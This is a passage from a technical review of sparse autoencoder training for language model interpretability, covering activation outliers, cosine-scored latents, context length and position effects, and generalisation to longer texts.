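Plotting the norms before choosing c shows whether the outliers form a separate group or a continuous tail. If a small group of tokens lies far from the rest and their vectors are nearly identical, dropping them from training loses little information, whether or not they are attention sinks. If the norms form a continuous tail, any cutoff is arbitrary and may remove real content, so rescaling to unit norm is safer. Dropping a fixed percentage of tokens is a poor substitute because it removes tokens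 even when there are no outliers.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trains a separate SAE on the 2.37% of image patches with the largest norms in a vision model. This is an option when the outliers are themselves of interest.

### How much a filter improves the dictionary

Delisle and Tan also trained small dictionaries with several of these treatments, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and TopK with 64 latents per token. Their filter dropped activations above ten times the median. They compared it with two methods that act on directions instead of tokens. One, which they call bypass, removes the PC1 component from each activation before training and adds it back to the reconstruction:

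x → x − μ − (v · (x − μ)) v

where μ is the mean activation and v the unit vector along PC1. The other, whitening, rescales all the principal components so that they have roughly equal variance.

The table gives the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each dictionary left unexplained, measured only on tokens below the cutoff. The bypass dictionaries use 63 latents plus the stored PC1 value.

| Model | Standard | Filter | Bypass | Whitening |
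|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8 | 34.3 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

In three of the four models, the treatments hardly matter for ordinary tokens. This fits the previous section's argument that a few latents can absorb a nearly constant outlier. Unit norm, tested on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, also made little difference when measured on all tokens. These SAEs used TopK, so high-norm tokens could not take active latents from other tokens. The benefit might be larger under BatchTopK.

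On Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, bypass and whitening helped considerably, while the filter made results on ordinary tokens worse. The cause is unclear, but it may be that the filter measured norms after subtracting a mean that the outliers had shifted. If 1% of tokens have norm 300 in one direction and the rest have norm 1, the mean moves by about 3, well away from the ordinary tokens. Recomputing the mean after filtering is safer.

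A badly placed mean can also kill latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied coordinates whose average value is large compared with their variation between tokens. They measure the severity as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate. A large μ gives a latent pointing away from it a negative score on every token, so the latent is dead from the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that TopK left dead at initialisation. These latents can revive once the SAE's bias has learned the mean, but that is very slow when γ is high. A norm filter doesn't help here, because all tokens share the offset. Subtracting the mean before training does, since it sets γ to zero.

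A dictionary trained on filtered activations also needs the same filter when it is used. When Delisle and Tan inserted their filtered dictionaries at every position, including the outliers, the prediction loss was 5.32 for GPT-2 and 3.77 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 4.11 and 3.04 for the standard dictionaries. Leaving the outlier activations unchanged when running the model avoids this increase.

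### Scoring latents by angle

The best-developed proposal for changing the encoder is in Naihin and Stambler's *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026). They argue that the language model normalises each activation before using it, so an encoder that responds to the norm detects something the model does not use. In their main experiment, they train SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text and BatchTopK with an average of 80 latents per token. The SAEs differ only in the encoder's score.

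A pure cosine score doesn't work because cosines never exceed one, which makes the latent values too small for the decoder to reconstruct long vectors. In an early test, 97% of the latents died. Naihin and Stambler therefore let the SAE learn the exponent a, either as one value shared by all latents or as a shared base plus a small offset for each latent. The single shared exponent settled at 0.26, while the per-latent exponents averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

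The paper presents this as a sign that training favours direction over norm, since the optimiser could have returned to a = 1. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because all exponents started at zero and the average at layer 27 may not have finished rising. It was about 0.01 after 5 million tokens, 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million.

The comparison used sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a label such as the language of a text or a person's profession. With a single latent, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 0.667 for the standard SAE to 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with separate ones. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the spread between runs was far smaller than the gain. FVE was about 0.77 for all three dictionaries. Training with exponents took 8 to 10% longer.

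Accuracy rose from 0.644 to 0.992 for identifying languages and from 0.515 to 0.813 for programming languages. The average gain across the remaining datasets was 9.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell only on sentiment in Amazon reviews, from 0.915 to 0.880. Naihin and Stambler suggest that the norm carries information about sentiment. But the version with one shared exponent reached 0.924 on the same task, so the drop may be due more to the separate exponents.

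Naihin and Stambler then matched latents between the two dictionaries, requiring similar directions and firing patterns. Only 8,661 matched, and using those alone reduced the probing gain to 2 points. The 55,789 unmatched latents of the standard SAE fired 22 times as often on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest. For the unmatched latents of the cosine SAE, the ratio was 4.7. They conclude that the standard SAE uses most of its capacity to detect norm and never learns many of the content features that the cosine SAE learns.

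Two further experiments support the chosen remedy. One swapped either the directions or the norms of activations between random pairs of tokens at layer 18. Swapping directions changed the model's output 219 times as much as swapping norms did. This shows that norm matters little for typical tokens, but it is weaker evidence about extreme outliers, because if they make up only about 1% of tokens, few random pairs include one.

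The other experiment tested whether the loss was the cause by dividing each token's squared error by its norm or squared norm. In runs with 50 million tokens, this raised single-latent accuracy from 0.530 to only 0.532 and 0.536, respectively, compared with 0.648 for the cosine score. Giving high-norm tokens less weight in the loss is therefore not enough to close the gap.

### An FVE of 0.77 and one of −184

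The standard SAE's FVE was 0.77 overall but −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, where its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. The cosine SAEs scored 0.25 and 0.33 on the same quarter. According to Naihin and Stambler, the contrast arises because FVE for a group divides by the variance within that group, which can be much smaller than the variance over all tokens.

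Both FVEs can be correct only if the total variance is implausibly large compared with V, the variance within the top quarter. An FVE of −184 means the squared error in that quarter is about 185V, so the average squared error over all tokens is at least 185V/4, or about 46V. An overall FVE of 0.77 means this average is 0.23 times the total variance, so the total variance would have to be at least 46V/0.23, or about 200V.

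This could happen only if the activations in the top quarter were nearly identical, which is unlikely because a quarter of all tokens must include many different words. Massive activations would make the explanation even less plausible. If under 1% of tokens account for 99% of the total variance, as Delisle and Tan found at layer 18 of this model, those tokens all fall in the top quarter and make its variance about four times the variance across all tokens.

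A simpler explanation is that the two scores cover different tokens. After removing the outliers, Delisle and Tan measured an FVE of 0.72 at the same layer for the *Qwen-Scope* dictionary with 100 latents per token, close to the overall score of 0.77. An SAE that reconstructed the outliers well would score above 0.99 with them included. The overall score therefore seems to cover only ordinary tokens, while the top quarter appears to include massive activations.

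### Whether a filter would have been enough

Naihin and Stambler don't mention BOS, first tokens, attention sinks or a norm filter, but their figures indicate that the data on which they analysed the latents included massive activations. When unmatched latents of the standard SAE fired, the token's norm averaged 9,689, or 48 times the overall average. The overall average was therefore about 200, while a typical norm at this layer is about 98, according to another of their figures. Delisle and Tan's results imply norms of roughly 11,000 for the outliers. If 1% of tokens had that norm and the rest had a typical one, the average would be about 200.

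It is less certain whether the training data also included those tokens. Reconstructions 9.5 times too long suggest that it did not, because on such tokens this error would have dominated the loss and training would have corrected it. But runs with the same settings and probing scores have an FVE of about 0.72 in one comparison and at least 0.97 in another. The higher value would be normal for an SAE trained and tested with outliers, which suggests that the training data did include them.

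If training did leave them out, many of the supposed norm detectors may be ordinary latents that fire on massive activations by chance, as in the calculation with random directions. Results from an automated grader fit this reading. It rated 20.1% of the standard SAE's latents interpretable, within the cosine SAEs' range of 19.2 to 21.3%, whereas a dictionary full of norm detectors should score lower.

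The probing gain may also come partly from using the cosine score at inference. Naihin and Stambler applied the cosine score to an SAE trained with the standard score, without changing its weights. Its probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of an SAE trained with the cosine score. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 0.766 to 0.698. Most of the useful directions must therefore have been in the standard dictionary already, which is evidence against the claim that it never learned them. Each swap also lowered FVE by about 0.1.

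Probes often average each latent over a whole text, as Delisle and Tan's do. One token with a norm 100 times larger than the others can then dominate the average. This would also explain why the cosine score still raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802 under ordinary TopK, where a token's norm can't affect which latents it uses but still multiplies their values. The missing control is to leave out massive activations when computing the probe's inputs, which requires no retraining. If the cosine score's advantage disappeared, a filter would have been enough for this benchmark.

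Probing accuracy clearly depends a lot on the details of the evaluation. Naihin and Stambler report accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in different experiments for standard SAEs with nominally the same settings and 50 million training tokens. The cosine version scored 7 to 12 points higher each time, but the standard baseline varied by 20 points between experiments.

Some benefits of the new encoder probably don't depend on outliers. Under AbsTopK, which keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, 92% of the standard SAE's latents died. Giving all encoder rows the same length reduced this to zero, even with the inner-product score. Rows of unequal length can cause a few latents to be selected on most tokens, regardless of the tokens' norms, so filtering out high-norm tokens doesn't fix the problem.

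Cosine scoring raised single-latent accuracy by only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and its advantage disappeared at deep layers in Pythia and Falcon models, which use a different kind of normalisation. For a new dictionary, a filter whose cutoff clearly separates outliers from other tokens is easier to try, provided that the same tokens are left out when computing scores and interpreting latents. Cosine scoring is most worth testing when the norms have a long tail with no gap, or when many latents die despite the usual countermeasures.

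## How context length sets the mix of positions

The training context length limits how far into a text tokens can be sampled, but the mix of positions depends as much on the documents' lengths. If every document has 500 tokens, a pipeline that accepts 32,768 tokens at once still collects nothing beyond position 500.

### A worked corpus

Suppose a corpus has 900 documents of 500 tokens, 90 of 5,000 and 10 of 50,000, which makes 1.4 million tokens. The simplest pipeline truncates, keeping the first T tokens of each document and discarding the rest. Position t then occurs once for every document that reaches it, so its share of the sample is

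share(t) = n(t) / (n(1) + n(2) + … + n(T))

where n(t) is the number of documents with at least t tokens. In this corpus, n(t) is 1,000 up to position 500, then 100 up to position 5,000, then 10 up to position 50,000.

Truncation at position 1,024 leaves 552,400 tokens. Positions 501 to 1,024 are about half of the permitted range but only 9.5% of the sample.

Truncating documents at 32,768 tokens leaves 1,227,680 tokens in total. Of these, 163,840 (13%) lie past position 16,384, but they all come from ten documents. If those documents are all novels, the dictionary's training data will include no code or conversations at those positions.

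Raising the context limit also changes each document's share of the sample. The 900 short documents supply 81% of the sample at the lower limit and 37% at the higher one, while the share from the ten longest rises from 2% to 27%. If dictionaries trained at the two limits differ, the reason may be the subject matter of the long documents rather than the later token positions. Drawing the same number of tokens from each document at both limits would separate the two explanations.

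### Truncating, cutting and packing

Cutting long documents into consecutive windows instead of truncating them keeps all 1.4 million tokens. With 1,024-token windows, however, 61% of those tokens come from beyond position 1,024 of their document, and the model processes each one with at most 1,023 tokens before it. The 40,000th token of a novel is in the sample, but its activation can't reflect anything from the early chapters unless text earlier in its window repeats it.

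Packing documents together makes all position numbers equally common, but a high number no longer implies that a token has a long context from its own document. A 500-token document at the end of a 32,768-token window has positions above 32,000, yet none of its tokens has more than 499 earlier tokens from the same document. The attention mask determines whether the model can also attend to the unrelated text earlier in the window.

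The table shows the three treatments applied to the invented corpus. The packing results are for documents in random order and exclude the incomplete last window.

| Limit | Treatment | Tokens kept | In the second half of a window | With at least half a window of their own document before them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | Truncate | 552,400 | 9% | 9% |
| 1,024 | Cut | 1,400,000 | 33% | 33% |
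| 1,024 | Pack | 1,400,000 | 50% | 32% |
| 32,768 | Truncate | 1,227,680 | 13% | 13% |
| 32,768 | Cut | 1,400,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 32,768 | Pack | 1,400,000 | 50% | 12% |

At the higher limit, counting window positions in the packed data would overstate the number of deep tokens by a factor of four. Counting the tokens that precede each sampled token in its own document is more informative.

Fixed-length windows are common in recent work. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) packs its text into sequences of 2,048 tokens and drops the first position of each, leaving 2,047 activations per sequence. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard fixed-length chunks of a training library called sparsify. Readers need the document lengths as well as the window length to work out how far into documents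 the sampled tokens fall, and *Qwen-Scope* does not give even the window length in its account of training.

### What longer windows cost

For each token, a language model with P parameters performs about 2P operations with its weights. Attention adds an amount that grows with the window, because each token looks back over half the window on average. With L layers and d coordinates per activation, the total is roughly

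operations per token ≈ 2P + 2LdT

In a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters, 26 layers and 2,304 coordinates, the weights account for 5.2 billion operations per token. If every layer attends to the whole window, attention adds 0.12 billion at 1,024 tokens and 3.9 billion at 32,768. A window 32 times as long therefore requires about 1.7 times as much computation per token.

The memory a long window needs depends on the attention implementation. A naive one stores a weight for every pair of tokens, or about a million numbers per head at 1,024 tokens and a billion at 32,768. Efficient implementations process the pairs in blocks and never store the full table, so one window of 32,768 tokens needs about as much memory as 32 windows of 1,024 processed together. But the long window comes from a single document, so the pipeline has to shuffle across more windows to get equally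 varied batches.

Each activation takes up the same disk space at any context length, but changing the length later means regenerating all the activations. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

### Why short sequences dominate at any length

A longer context limit does little to correct another imbalance in the sample, which arises because some words and phrases are much more common than others. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) counted n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) in a large collection of web text and found that many short ones were more than a million times as frequent as an arbitrary n-gram.

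This matters because the last few tokens largely determine the direction of an activation. Dooms and Wilhelm found that in GPT-2 small, the last three tokens alone generally approximated the full-text activation well at every layer. The approximation is good only in squared error, however. *Tokenized SAEs*, a longer online post on the same method, notes that it does not predict the next token nearly as well. The part of the activation that depends on distant text is therefore small in magnitude but important to the model. Local features have the advantage in both frequency (p) and strength (a) in the formula p(a² − λ).

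Dooms and Wilhelm tested the effect on trained dictionaries by running short n-grams through RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. At layers 5, 8 and 11, more frequent tokens had lower reconstruction error. Frequent n-grams also activated fewer latents, as one would expect if the SAE had a few latents specific to each one. The relationship between frequency and error was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because frequent pairs consist of frequent tokens.

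Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the latents reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs, with some latents in both groups. At layer 8, 24% did not respond to any single token. A minority of that layer's latents stayed inactive on all of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to have more interesting meanings.

These estimates probably overstate the problem. A latent that fires on "Paris" with no other context may also fire on descriptions of the city that don't name it, which would make it more than a token detector. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody retrained the SAE on text with more even n-gram frequencies. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives another reason for single-token latents, which is that much of a token's activation has to encode its place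 in the context and what comes next. If so, such latents would form even in a balanced sample.

Longer windows reduce the imbalance caused by early positions, but not the imbalance caused by common words. The three positions after BOS, where the model has almost no context, make up 4.7% of a 64-token window and 0.3% of a 1,024-token one. A word that makes up 4% of the text makes up about 4% of the sample at any window length, and its activations resemble one another wherever it occurs.

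Dooms and Wilhelm therefore store the token's contribution separately, in a lookup table with one learned vector for each item in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

x̂ = D f(x) + c + r(w)

where w is the current token and r(w) its vector in the table. The vector starts at half the activation that the model produces when w directly follows BOS, and training then adjusts it. The encoder's formula is unchanged, so the table is needed only for reconstruction. The latents no longer have to rebuild the typical activation for "Paris" and can describe how the context has changed it.

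On GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the table matched the reconstruction of ordinary ones while using about 25% fewer active latents, and they reached the final scores of ordinary TopK dictionaries 6 to 10 times faster. Fewer than 5% of their latents fired on any single token. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, inserting the ordinary dictionary raised the prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for the one with the table, though both had trained on only 70 million tokens. In a blind rating of 20 latents from each dictionary, average complexity for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but the sample is too small to support firm conclusions.

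According to the *Tokenized SAEs* post, the table adds about 5% to the computation but triples the size of the GPT-2 dictionaries. A fairer baseline would be an ordinary SAE with three times as many latents. With the table, between 10% and 50% of the latents were dead, up to twice as many as without it. The post acknowledges that the benefit may shrink in larger models and wider dictionaries, where a few thousand token detectors take up less of the capacity.

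A lookup table frees latents for contextual features, but it doesn't change which positions are in the sample.

### Error at early and late positions

Two 2024 studies measured how reconstruction error varies with position in fairly short texts. In one, Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts and found that later positions were harder to reconstruct. They suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions because the model has processed more text.

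Lieberum and colleagues measured error by position for dictionaries in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 131,000 latents. Error rose quickly from near zero over the first few tokens, and then depended on where in the layer the activations came from:

- For the output of the attention heads, error kept rising but was almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the output of the feed-forward (MLP) block, it peaked at around the tenth token and then fell slightly.
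- For the residual stream, it rose throughout and levelled off more gradually than for attention.

They suspect that attention does more once there is enough earlier text to draw on, whereas feed-forward blocks mostly process local patterns such as n-grams. Other layers, dictionary sizes and sparsity settings gave similar curves. The effect on the model's predictions was too noisy to measure well, though the first few tokens seemed slightly less affected.

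Repetition probably explains much of the low error at the start. The activation of the first word after BOS depends only on that word, so it is identical in every window that begins with it. If 4 billion tokens are cut into windows of 1,024, a word that opens 1% of the windows adds about 39,000 copies of the same vector to the SAE's training data. By the tenth token, almost every context is new, so exact repeats are rare.

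Some latents also track position. In dictionaries for GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents were always the same pair. One was active on about 40% of tokens and responded more strongly later in the context, while the other was active on about 35% and responded more strongly earlier, excluding the first token. Together they account for an average of about 0.75 active latents per token. Gao and colleagues trained these dictionaries on 64-token contexts, so "late" means close to position 64, and the result doesn't show how such latents behave on longer texts.

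Because of the position effect, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) left out early tokens when studying SAE error in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran 300 contexts of 1,024 tokens and kept only activations after position 200, about 247,000 in total. They chose this cutoff for analysis, and using it in training could discard too much data. The cutoff removes 20% of a full 1,024-token window, but 36% of the invented corpus truncated at that length, because the short documents lose 200 of their 500 tokens.

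There are few newer measurements by position. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) again evaluates on sequences of 1,024 tokens but reports only averages over positions. Delisle and Tan recently compared three window lengths, evaluating one released SAE for Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents per token, on about 100,000 tokens at each length. PC1 is again the first principal component, which massive activations dominate.

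| Window | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 67% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049, packed | 33% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The same dictionary seems to get five times worse by the usual score as the window grows, but slightly better outside PC1. Longer windows contain proportionally fewer outliers, so the usual score moves closer to the score for ordinary content. Packing is unlikely to explain the small improvement outside PC1, because only 22 of the 100,000 tokens in the longest windows were separators between texts.

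The improvement is compatible with the 2024 results because FVU divides the error by the variance, so it can fall while the error itself rises if activations vary more at later positions. These figures are also averages over whole windows, and the first hundred tokens, where most of the change seems to occur, make up only 5% of the longest windows. For ordinary tokens between positions 100 and 2,000, the evidence so far suggests that position has a modest effect on error. A difference in total FVU between dictionaries tested at 128 and 2,049 tokens may have little to do with the dictionaries themselves.

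## Using a dictionary on texts longer than it was trained on

An SAE accepts an activation from any position, so a researcher can apply a dictionary trained on 128-token texts to the 1,000th token of a document. Two experiments from 2024 tested dictionaries on texts up to eight times the training length. The dictionaries for GPT-2 small broke down soon after the training length, while those for Llama-3.1-8B got only slightly worse. This is probably partly because the two models encode position differently, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

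### GPT-2 small at 1,024 tokens

The first experiment used RES-JB, the public dictionaries that Dooms and Wilhelm tested with short n-grams. Each has about 24,000 latents and was trained on 128-token pieces of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The researchers ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in windows of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts. The training and test texts came from the same corpus, so they differed only in length.

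Squared error, L0 and delta loss followed reasonable trends up to position 128 and then rose steeply. More latents fired at late positions, yet the reconstructions got worse, so many of the extra latents must have fired incorrectly. The dictionaries for layers 1 to 4 deteriorated much more than those for later layers. The dictionary for layer 12, the output of the final block, worked well until about position 200, while the one for layer 0 worked well only up to its training length. Activation norms were slightly smaller at late positions than at early ones, so the size of the activations doesn't explain the deterioration.

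The researchers also inserted reconstructions while the model answered 1,000 questions from each of two fiction-based tests. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a short passage, early-layer dictionaries hardly reduced the model's accuracy of 26.6%, while late-layer ones reduced it noticeably. On the Children's Book Test, which provides 20 sentences of context, early-layer dictionaries reduced accuracy from 41.9% to about zero, while late-layer ones preserved about two-thirds of it. Results on short passages were therefore a poor guide to which layer to choose for long ones.

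### Llama-3.1-8B at 8,192 tokens

The second experiment is in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which presents 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them using TopK, with 50 latents per token, on the first 1,024 tokens of documents from SlimPajama, a mixture of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. After training, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold at which an average of 50 latents fire on the training text. L0 can then rise on unfamiliar input, which TopK would prevent.

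The test used the 166 documents in L-Eval, a benchmark for long texts, that had more than 8,192 tokens. Each was cut to that length, for a total of about 1.3 million tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 was 55 instead of 50.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Absolute | Rotary |
| Training length | 128 | 1,024 |
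| Test length | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Training text | OpenWebText | SlimPajama |
| Test text | OpenWebText | L-Eval documents |
| Latents that fire | All with a positive value | All above a threshold |
| Error at late positions | Much higher | 12% higher |
| L0 at late positions | Much higher | 55 instead of 50 |

He and colleagues report that the decline levels off at around 8,192 tokens. But they tested no longer texts, and Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000 tokens, so the result covers only a sixteenth of its context length. They also measured only error and L0 on these documents, not delta loss, so the effect on the model's predictions is unknown.

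### Absolute and rotary position encoding

GPT-2 uses absolute position encoding. It has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector for the token:

x₀(t) = E(w) + P(t)

Here w is the token at position t, E(w) is the token's vector, and P(t) is the position's vector. A dictionary trained on 128-token texts has no training examples that include P(129) or any later position vector.

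Llama and most other recent models use rotary encoding, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. If R(m) is the rotation for position m, the attention score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

(R(m) q) · (R(n) k) = q · R(n − m) k

The attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions, so the activation of a token at position 5,000 contains no unfamiliar position vector. Long texts still contain new distances, up to 8,191 in the Llama test compared with 1,023 in training, but these will barely affect heads that attend mainly to nearby tokens.

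GPT-2's layer 0 shows how an unfamiliar position vector disrupts a dictionary. No transformer block has run yet, so the activation is exactly the token embedding plus the position vector, E(w) + P(t), and researchers could compute it for every combination of token and position. In the layer-0 dictionary trained on 128-token texts, only about 50 of the 24,576 latents tracked position. Each responded to a short range of positions, probably because neighbouring position vectors are so similar that the sparsity penalty discourages a separate latent for each position.

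Past position 128, these latents fired as though the token were much earlier in the text. Latents for words and symbols also became unreliable. For example, one for arrows such as "->" fired on the word fragment "leep". The dictionary's squared error was significantly worse than that of a random vector of similar norm, which itself has about twice the error of a vector of zeros.

The researchers distinguish two sources of error. The dictionary has no directions for the new position vectors, so it can't reconstruct them, and its encoder never learned to keep other latents from activating on them.

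### Does this explain the later layers?

The researchers who ran the GPT-2 length test accepted this explanation for layer 0 but doubted it for later layers. Activations at layer 0 have about a tenth the norm of those at any later layer, so P(t) can be only a small part of a later activation. Missing a component of that size completely would raise the dictionary's squared error by at most 1% of the activation's squared norm.

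As in the earlier calculation with random directions, accidental firing should also become rarer when the unfamiliar vector is shorter. Suppose all 24,576 latents have encoder rows of length one and scores that fall short of the firing point by 5% of the activation's norm. Adding an unfamiliar vector as long as the activation would make about 2,000 of them fire, while adding one a tenth as long would make practically none fire.

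The pattern across layers doesn't fit the simple explanation either. P(t) becomes relatively small right after the first block, but the dictionaries for layers 1 to 4 were among the worst.

However, GPT-2's blocks can also use P(t) to compute new and longer vectors that depend on position. In a separate experiment with TopK dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 small, average latent values rose and fell with position, completing about two cycles over 1,024 tokens in most layers and four in layers 1 to 3. When the researcher set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them, the pattern disappeared. Position therefore affects latent values well beyond layer 0, and the pattern differs in nearly the same early layers where the dictionaries failed most badly.

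The sharp change at position 128 also suggests that position is responsible. A token with 140 tokens before it has hardly more context than one with 120, so richer context should increase the error gradually. The damage was also greatest in early layers, whereas richer context should matter most in later ones, where the model has combined more information from distant text. Position signals that the model computes from P(t) are the most likely explanation for layers 1 to 4. The slower decline at layer 12 may have a different cause.

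A direct test would be to give GPT-2 a 100-token passage but assign its tokens positions 500 to 599, leaving the beginning-of-sequence token at the first position. The amount of context would then be within the range used to train the dictionary, and only the positions would be new. If the error still rose sharply at every layer, richer context could not be the reason.

### How much depends on rotary encoding

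Rotary encoding is a plausible reason for the milder decline in Llama, but the experiments don't isolate it. The layer-0 study reports that SAEs for Pythia models, which also use rotary encoding, don't seem to have the same problem, though it gives no figures. Some Pythia models are about as small as GPT-2 small, so size alone may not explain the contrast. Delisle and Tan found that error outside the first principal component stayed nearly constant up to 2,049 tokens in Pythia-160M, but this would be further evidence only if the dictionary had been trained on shorter windows.

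The training lengths may matter as well. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error changes most over the first hundred or so tokens. A 128-token training window includes few tokens past that point, unlike a 1,024-token window. Going from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens could therefore be easier than going from 128 to 1,024, even though both are eightfold increases.

The Llama dictionaries' threshold probably helps too. In the RES-JB dictionaries, any positive score makes a latent fire, so slight interference can make many latents fire weakly. A threshold removes these weak responses, so L0 rises only when the interference is strong. To separate the effect of position encoding from the other factors, one could train dictionaries of the same type on 128-token texts for GPT-2 small and a Pythia model of similar size, then test both at 1,024 tokens.

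### Position-tracking latents in Gemma 2

Even with rotary encoding, a model can compute how far into a text a token is. For example, if an attention head spreads its weight evenly over all tokens so far, the beginning-of-sequence token receives a weight of 1/t at position t. The head's output then includes that token's value vector scaled by 1/t, which would add a position signal to the residual stream without a position vector.

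Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found position-tracking latents among the dense latents (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens) in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which uses rotary encoding. They ran 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how much of each activation lay along each dense latent's decoder direction. They then computed the rank correlation of this amount with the token's distance from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the input. They counted latents with a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 as tracking position.

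Latents that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while those that track distance from the start of the input appeared throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries.

In a separate experiment at layer 25, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed the directions of all dense latents from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original dictionary or a comparison dictionary trained after removing the directions of the same number of ordinary latents. Dense latents seem to reflect something in the language model, not merely a fault in SAE training.

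If a longer text has sentences and paragraphs of ordinary length, only the latents that track distance from the start of the input should have to represent new values. How badly they fail probably depends on how their activation varies with position. A latent whose activation rises steadily may continue to rise sensibly past the training length, but one that covers a narrow range of positions, like those in GPT-2's layer 0, contributes nothing useful beyond that range.

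The Gemma study was better suited to finding the first kind. Rank correlation detects a steady rise or fall but can miss a peak in the middle, and latents with narrow peaks would often fire on less than 10% of tokens. The study also stopped at 1,024 tokens, so it doesn't show what these latents do on longer texts.

A position signal like 1/t would help explain why the decline in Llama levelled off. The value of 1/t falls from 1 to about 0.001 over the first 1,024 positions, then by less than another 0.001 up to position 8,192. If the model's position signal changes this slowly at late positions, training a dictionary on 1,024-token texts covers nearly the signal's full range. This is a conjecture, since He and colleagues did not examine position-tracking latents.

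### Separating length from text type

The 12% increase in Llama can't be attributed to length alone, because the type of text also changed: the comparison is between the ends of long L-Eval documents and SlimPajama documents cut to 1,024 tokens. The SlimPajama average also includes early tokens, which are often easier to reconstruct.

The ordinary effect of position could account for a noticeable part of the increase. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which trains an SAE on 1,024-token contexts, reports that its reconstruction measures vary by less than 5% across positions. For instance, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction ranges from 0.954 to 0.957. But a small difference in cosine similarity can mean a larger difference in error. With the best possible scaling, the unexplained share of the squared norm is one minus the squared cosine, which is 9.0% at the low end of this range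 and 8.4% at the high end. The worst positions therefore have about 7% more error than the best, even though all of them are within the training length.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that texts unlike a language model's training data activate more latents and often have higher reconstruction error. The 10% rise in L0 and 12% rise in error seen in Llama could therefore come from the subject matter or style of the L-Eval documents, even if length had no effect.

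Another generalisation test by He and colleagues suggests that the dictionaries tolerate some changes of text. The team applied dictionaries trained on the base model to chat histories and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Delta loss and L0 did not get significantly worse, except in the final layer. For one dictionary at layer 15, delta loss was even lower on the chats, at 0.090 compared with 0.162 for the base model, but the team cautions that the chat task may be less sensitive to reconstruction errors. The test did not measure how L-Eval's documents would score at ordinary lengths.

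A low average error is also weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the latents that another corpus would produce. In GPT-2 small, dictionaries trained on different corpora reconstructed activations from each other's corpora reasonably well but shared only 6% to 29% of their latents. Dictionaries trained on the same corpus from different random initializations shared at least 55%.

Running the same tokens with two context lengths would remove the difference in text type. For a token at position 8,000, the researcher would record one activation with all the preceding text and another with only the preceding 1,023 tokens. Any difference in the dictionary's error would then be due to the longer context.

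That difference would still combine two effects. More context may make activations harder to reconstruct for any dictionary, or this particular dictionary may simply have had no practice with them. A second dictionary, trained on the same number of tokens but in long windows, can separate the two. Let S be the short-trained dictionary and L the long-trained one, and let e be the squared error with full or cut context. The cost of training on short texts is

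[e_S(full) − e_S(cut)] − [e_L(full) − e_L(cut)]

Suppose S's error rises from 0.0077 to 0.0086 with full context, and L's rises from 0.0077 to 0.0083. The increases are 0.0009 and 0.0006, so two-thirds of S's increase comes from harder activations and one-third from its short training texts. If we had compared against the training corpus instead, we would have attributed the whole increase to length.

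### Tests at 32,000 tokens and fine-tuning on longer texts

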